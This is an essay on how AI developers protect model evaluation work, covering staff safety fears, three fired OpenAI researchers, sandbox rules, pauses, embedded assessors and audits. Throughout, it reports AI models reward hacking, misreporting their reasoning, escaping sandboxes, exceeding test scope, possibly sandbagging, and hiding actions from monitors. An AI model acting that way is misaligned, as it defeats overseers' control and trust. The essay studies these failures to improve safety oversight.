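Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that by November 2026, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

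The sources described models that cheated to earn rewards and gave misleading accounts of their reasoning. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that staff found it difficult or even impossible to control the systems during some tests. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. They also felt that executives were "out of touch with the severity of safety risks", according to an Axios passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

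OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it was willing to hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security.

Anthropic added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The damage at Hugging Face supports this, since an internal OpenAI research model did most of it. A warning can therefore stop a launch without stopping the dangerous test.

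Vaughan's account of drift doesn't fit these employees well, because they hadn't grown used to the danger. Her idea of structural secrecy might fit better, if executives saw only summaries of the tests that had alarmed the people running them. But some senior people had publicly shared the concern. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Infobae lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The letter didn't call for an immediate slowdown, so the executives could sign it and still go ahead with their next launch.

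With two dozen sources, this is more than one person's grievance, but the sources don't show what share of employees agree. The published accounts don't connect the concerns to a particular model or launch date, so the concerns are hard to check, and hard for a manager to act on without stopping a great deal of work.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees. In a statement quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the company said that they had mishandled sensitive information. All three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, were safety researchers who had publicly expressed concern about AI. David Robinson resigned over the company's safety culture the same week.

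The most detailed account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to him on Signal, a private messaging app. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

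| Researcher | The researcher's account | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although he was its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation | He and the others broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| Balesni | He had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
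| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company to remove; she opened one message by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for their safety work. Korbak had been arguing against new designs that would make it harder to monitor a model's reasoning. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason for dismissing him verbally and without details. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

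Outsiders can't settle this dispute. A company has to protect its designs, and it may have legal reasons not to describe an employee's misconduct in public. But it could still give the employees a written explanation, which all three say they never received.

The dismissals could discourage warnings even if all three were justified. In an open letter, the researchers wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" and no longer knew where they stood, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Whatever protection whistleblower law offers, an employee who can't tell what conduct led to a dismissal will probably avoid anything similar, including permitted conversations with outside evaluators.

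The evidence of this fear comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed, who have an interest in the dispute. Only three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which suggests the company had tolerated open criticism until then. Asking OpenAI's safety staff to respond to Edmondson's seven statements before and after October would have shown whether the dismissals changed this.

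The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a research leader told staff the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Clear written rules would take OpenAI little effort and would help whichever side is right. thezvi argues that employees will also need to see people raise concerns without damaging their careers.

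### The warnings nobody hears about

All these cases share a serious weakness as evidence. Reporters look for ignored warnings after a disaster, and they usually find some. They seldom hear about a warning that led someone to fix a fault, or one that managers rightly dismissed. A company that receives hundreds of warnings a year will almost certainly have overruled somebody before any given accident.

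A few publicly documented warnings did work. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns, according to DT Next. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. Both decisions came after the Hugging Face break-in, when attention to such risks was high. That caution may not last, since NASA also became more cautious after the Challenger accident but later lost Columbia.

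Counting ignored warnings can make the worse company look better. Two companies might each have 20 serious faults in a year. At one, people speak freely and report all 20, along with 180 false alarms. At the other, people are afraid to speak and make only a tenth as many reports, so there are fewer warnings to ignore.

| In one year | People speak freely | People are afraid to speak |
|---|---|---|
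| Serious faults | 20 | 20 |
| Serious faults that someone reports | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Reported faults that managers fix | 16 | 0 |
| Correct warnings that managers ignore | 4 | 2 |
| Serious faults that remain | 4 | 20 |

A reporter could find four ignored warnings at the open company and only two at the frightened one, even though the frightened company leaves five times as many faults in place. The error records from Edmondson's hospital units were probably misleading in the same way.

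A company could correct for this by recording every warning when someone raises it, before anyone knows the outcome. Each entry would state what might go wrong, how likely the person thinks it is, who decided what to do, and why. After a set period, perhaps six months, someone would add what happened. The record would have to include false alarms and warnings that managers overruled and that led to no harm.

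It is harder to judge whether a warning was right when managers act on it, because nobody sees what the stopped launch would have done. Testers could keep examining the withheld model in a secure environment to find out whether the fault was real. To estimate how many warnings staff never gave, the company could survey them anonymously and ask after each incident who had noticed something and kept quiet.

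OpenAI says it has internal channels for safety concerns, so it may already have some of this information. With a few years of entries, managers could check how often a serious fault occurred when a tester had put the chance at 20 per cent, and use that when deciding whether to delay the next launch.

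## Which arrangements protect evaluation work, and how good is the evidence for them?

Developers introduced most of the protections for evaluation work in 2026, so there has been little time to see what they prevent. Some resemble measures that researchers have tested in hospitals, factories and polluting industries. The evidence from those fields is often better, but applying it to a small team testing an AI model takes some care.

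### A guaranteed number of days

A developer can protect testing time by promising a minimum period before it sets a launch date. The promise works only if the period starts when testers receive the final checkpoint. Otherwise the developer could hand over an early version on the first day of a 15-day period and the final one on the twelfth, and still keep the promise.

If a drug company submits major new data during a review, the FDA can extend its own deadline by three months. An evaluation agreement could similarly add days to the deadline whenever the developer replaces the checkpoint.

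The patent study is the best evidence that guaranteed time would help, because the same examiners granted more applications when they had fewer hours. It can't show how many days an AI evaluation needs. No single number would suit both a light automated test and a trial with human volunteers, and a ten-day minimum may soon become the maximum in practice. Testing is harder to cut back when the agreement lists the tests as well as the days. The agreement should also state how many runs the testers can make, since a connection limited to 100 runs a day allows only 1,000 in ten days.

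Another option is to stop tying the tests to a launch. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that outside evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The evaluators would then know a company's systems before launch week. But if the company releases a model every six weeks, two launches could pass between reports, so the evaluators would still need a way to say that they hadn't finished testing a particular model.

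### Pauses and what ends them

A pause gives a team time for repairs, but how much it helps depends largely on the condition for ending it. Anthropic began moving teams to security work in April, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as a response to the July incidents. According to Anthropic, most of these teams had met their exit criteria by early summer. Outside evaluations, which the security drive had overlooked, were still poorly protected while teams were meeting those criteria.

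After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It restarted most of this work only after building software to detect escape attempts in real time, and it kept some training environments closed until a person could review them. Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found several faulty sandbox settings that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It could have done this search without a pause.

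In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It paused again in September, after a model gained unauthorised internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Confidence alone is a weak criterion for ending a pause, because the people judging it usually want to restart. It would be more convincing if engineers who hadn't built the new safeguards spent two days trying to get past them and failed. The incident behind the September pause came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Without knowing what OpenAI had required before it restarted, outsiders can't tell whether the August safeguards were inadequate or were good enough to catch the next problem early.

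### Named owners

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 makes the chief executive, or someone he designates, responsible for the final decision on a launch. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Anthropic's framework of October 2024 gave the decision jointly to the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who makes sure the company carries out its safety policy.

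These rules cover who decides on a launch, but not who checks that a sandbox has no internet connection. Anthropic and Irregular had trouble with a smaller duty like this.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to allocate responsibility for serious risks at every level of the organisation. They also promise to separate owning a risk from monitoring it, so the executive who monitors a risk can't also run the research that creates it. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

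The evidence that named owners help is mostly indirect. Studies of role ambiguity link clearly defined jobs to slightly better performance, but they don't show that a sign-off prevents accidents. An executive can sign without reading the results, or without time to think about them, as could easily have happened with GPT-4o. A sign-off is more informative if the executive also has to write down which results they saw and what would have changed their mind.

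Charnock and colleagues want developers to make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to outside evaluators' findings. Developers would then publish which recommendations they accepted and report their progress. This arrangement fits Bovens's definition of accountability better than a signature does, because outsiders could question the decision.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

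In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It follows the same practices internally and has resumed outside hacking evaluations on these terms.

| Practice | Fault it addresses | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sandbox offline by default and verify this before every evaluation | An open connection that nobody had checked | Some tests need the internet, and a repeated check can become a formality |
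| Confirm that the task is solvable | Models look for other routes when a task is impossible | A hard new task takes skilled time to check |
| State the scope in every prompt, as instructions | The old prompt made a false claim about the internet and set no limits | Models exceeded the scope that UK AISI had stated |
| Monitor the model live and end any run that leaves the scope | People read transcripts months later, if at all | The monitor can miss an unfamiliar kind of escape |

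Before an evaluation starts, testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape from it, ideally inside a second sandbox and always under close supervision. Anthropic wants them to do this at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If a model finds a way out once in 1,000 attempts, 50 practice attempts have only a 5 per cent chance of revealing the flaw, but an evaluation of 3,000 runs has a 95 per cent chance of triggering it. Practice could also miss a weakness if the model found it but underperformed on purpose and did not report it.

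The rules closely match the known failures, as expected, since they were written afterwards. Nobody has published how often sandboxes failed before and after testers adopted the rules, so the case that they work still rests mostly on common sense.

These checks also take time. An outside group with three working days could easily spend one of them on the checks, and Anthropic's post doesn't mention extra days to make up for it. The rules cover only tests of Anthropic's models. OpenAI reported in August that two outside partners had found its models going beyond the boundaries of their tests. An evaluator that works for both companies would have an easier job if the companies agreed on one set of rules.

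### Stopping a run without a manager

Anthropic has partly automated the decision to stop a run. When its software detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The best evidence on staff who have to act without a manager comes from hospitals. Many let nurses call an emergency team when a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs cross a written limit, without asking the patient's doctor first. In the MERIT study (Hillman et al., *The Lancet*, 2005), researchers randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams. Staff in those hospitals called for emergency help far more often, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care wasn't significantly lower than in the other hospitals.

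One likely reason is that staff often didn't call the team even when a patient met the criteria. An evaluation team could have the same problem if its members need courage to follow the rule. Software that ends the run avoids this, but only for problems it can detect.

Appointing deputies is a remedy that takes fewer resources. Suppose each person with stop authority has an 80 per cent chance of answering within 30 minutes. One deputy raises the chance that somebody answers to 96 per cent, and a second raises it above 99 per cent. This assumes that each person's availability is independent of the others'. Deputies don't help when everyone with stop authority is unavailable for the same reason, such as being on the same flight to a launch event.

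OpenAI is also centralising its response to incidents. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, different groups knew about the unauthorised internet access, the message board and the compromised service. A central group that receives every report has a better chance of connecting them, but it can become overloaded, as a single manager can. It makes sense to centralise the record and the decision to restart, while leaving the decision to stop with whoever is watching the run.

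### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors, who work inside a developer, could notice a rushed test or an ignored alert that someone testing the finished model from outside would not see.

Two pilots suggest that bringing in outside evaluators can work. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several weaknesses the company didn't know about. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

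These pilots are some of the best direct evidence for any measure discussed here, because the evaluators found real faults before they had caused a known incident. But OpenAI's own staff might have found the same faults if they'd had three uninterrupted weeks. The evaluators also hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes when they published.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. They cover quite different work:

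| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second, broader assessment depends on further agreement |
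| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. This arrangement is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

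The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that it refused, according to terms thezvi quoted.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to an NPR report carried in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who thinks her manager rushed a test would be unlikely to speak up under these rules.

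In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standard yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

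Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulties or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but METR's agreement supports the article's criticism of the assessment's scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the work will be narrower than METR had proposed.

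The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, but the assessments could still be useful, since the two earlier pilots were smaller and still found faults. For the problems of rushed tests and unclear responsibility, the larger gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce may come closest in early 2027. It and OpenAI intend to spend about eight more weeks on a second assessment, which would include how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model.

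Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix faults before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for a security hole that someone could exploit, but much less so for a finding that a team had too little time to test a model, because publishing that finding does not help attackers.

### Who pays the assessor?

Anthropic has offered outside evaluators broader access than OpenAI has. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises Accenture's evaluators access comparable to an employee's, although the two companies were still working out many of the details. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. For now, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or governments.

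On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter about what makes an evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they opposed any payment that depends on the findings and any other significant business between an evaluator and a frontier developer. Accenture would have difficulty meeting the second condition, because it and Anthropic had announced a joint business in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies.

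An experiment in India shows why it matters who pays auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For randomly chosen factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

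Several things changed at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. AI evaluators also have no simple reading that someone else could recheck. But the experiment is still strong evidence that people in the same profession can behave very differently when the client no longer controls the job. Large developers could easily afford to pay into a similar fund.

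Evaluators can have conflicts of interest other than funding. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A company can also deny an evaluator access to a model. ITPro carried a report that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing.

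### Protection for people who speak up

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Most in-house evaluators would qualify. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

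The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. This could help someone whose manager would otherwise leave their warning unanswered.

The law protects reports to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on them, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators or journalists. OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed was partly about contact with outsiders, so the law might not have helped them. An evaluator who is uneasy about a rushed test may also find it hard to show a specific danger.

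SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but defines them narrowly. Loss of control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control. Most incidents that evaluators could learn from would probably fall outside a definition that requires death or injury.

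Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of smaller aviation mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removed their names before sharing the lessons. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't punish them. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Aviation safety reports have alerted airlines and regulators to many hazards, but they can't show how often a mistake happens, because people choose whether to file one. AI companies could use a similar system to report sandboxes left open and alerts dismissed too quickly. There are so few frontier developers that removing a name may not hide who wrote a report. Someone outside the companies would have to combine the details of several incidents before publishing them.

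### Audits by law and by agreement

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety rules. Charnock and colleagues list it among the regulatory requirements for outside scrutiny. The audit requirement addresses a weakness of embedded assessments, since a developer that dislikes its assessor must still be audited.

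An audit of a company's policy is only as strict as the policy. The law requires developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties. Anthropic's framework provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so when they are "available and feasible". An auditor could confirm that a company followed such a policy even if outside evaluators had only three days to test its latest model. If the company promised them ten working days with the final checkpoint, the auditor could check whether they got that time.

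The EU's Code more directly requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looked early for evaluators and found none suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal while the qualified groups remain so small.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, so the accord may already have had some influence. But signatories could abandon it when a competitor gets ahead, just when evaluators would most need its protection.

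### Would it help to copy nuclear plants and airports?

Robinson and others want AI companies to borrow practices from nuclear power and aviation, such as on-site inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating plant and can order a plant to shut down. OpenAI's embedded assessors have an office but no comparable power.

Inspection works in at least some industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces in California that the state had chosen at random for safety inspections. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent compared with similar workplaces that inspectors hadn't visited, with no detectable job losses. But the inspectors had legal powers and could recognise a dangerous machine. An inspector of AI evaluations would have fewer established rules to enforce.

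Evaluation teams could also copy working practices from other fields. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, including air traffic control, a nuclear plant and aircraft carriers, and called them high reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck must halt flights if he sees a danger. Nobody punishes him if he is wrong. The crew trains constantly, several people listen for the same mistakes, and in an emergency whoever knows most makes the decisions.

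This research can't establish that these habits caused the good record, because the group picked organisations that were already doing well. A carrier with the same habits and many accidents wouldn't have been in the study. Carriers also repeat the same operations thousands of times, with large crews and budgets, whereas evaluators regularly face new models with new abilities.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts affect each other in unexpected ways and where trouble spreads too fast for people to intervene. Extra safety devices can make this worse because they add more parts that can fail. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit to make it safer broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

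Scott Sagan tested both views on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and largely sided with Perrow. The US Air Force kept a bomber flying near Thule, in Greenland, partly to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the early-warning radar there. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the radar, the crash could have looked like the kind of attack the bomber was there to confirm.

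Backups also fail together more often than people expect. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of escape attempts, and a fifth of those misses come from a weakness that every monitor shares, perhaps because they all use the same AI model. Two monitors together miss about 2.6 per cent of attempts, and three miss about 2.1 per cent. If their misses were independent, three monitors would miss only 0.1 per cent. The third monitor therefore adds little protection, but someone still has to maintain it and answer its false alarms.

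Perrow's argument applies even more strongly to AI sandboxes because models, unlike reactor valves, may look for flaws in the safeguards. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in a shared service that was meant to help contain them, so adding more such software could have given them more to attack. A machine with no network connection is a simpler barrier, with less to go wrong.

But evaluators can usually stop their work more safely than reactor operators or pilots can. A reactor stays hot after it shuts down, and a plane can't stop in the air. Evaluators who end a run usually lose only time and computing power, as long as the model hasn't already left the sandbox. They can therefore easily adopt the carrier's rule that anyone may stop the work, which requires no extra equipment.

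### What a team of five can adopt

A team of five can't have separate people for oversight, monitoring and audit, or keep someone awake to watch every run. Four people working 40 hours each would cover 160 of the week's 168 hours, and the fifth would have to cover the other eight as well as do the testing. The team can restrict risky tests to office hours, or have software end a run when nobody answers an alert. If the software waits 30 minutes, a run that triggers an alert at 3:00 a.m. would end by 3:30 unless someone answered, and the team could investigate when they start work.

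Before the model arrives, the team can write a one-page mandate that states which decision the results will inform, which tests have to be complete, who can postpone the launch and who replaces that person when they're away. The head of the team should ask a senior manager to sign it, because the team can't give itself authority over a launch. If nobody will sign, the team learns early that it probably doesn't have that authority.

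It should also give each duty in a test to one named person, and have someone else try to load a web page from inside the sandbox before the runs start. This check takes a few minutes. A fuller check of the sandbox and the tasks might take two people one day. A team of five has 50 working days in a ten-day window, so the fuller check would use 4 per cent of its time. In a three-day window it would use 13 per cent, and the team would have a good reason to ask for longer.

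People in a small team often share the same assumptions, so a second opinion from outside the team is more useful. Two small evaluation groups could read a sample of each other's transcripts and check each other's sandboxes, if their contracts with developers allowed it. They would need to agree on this before launch week, when neither would have time to spare.
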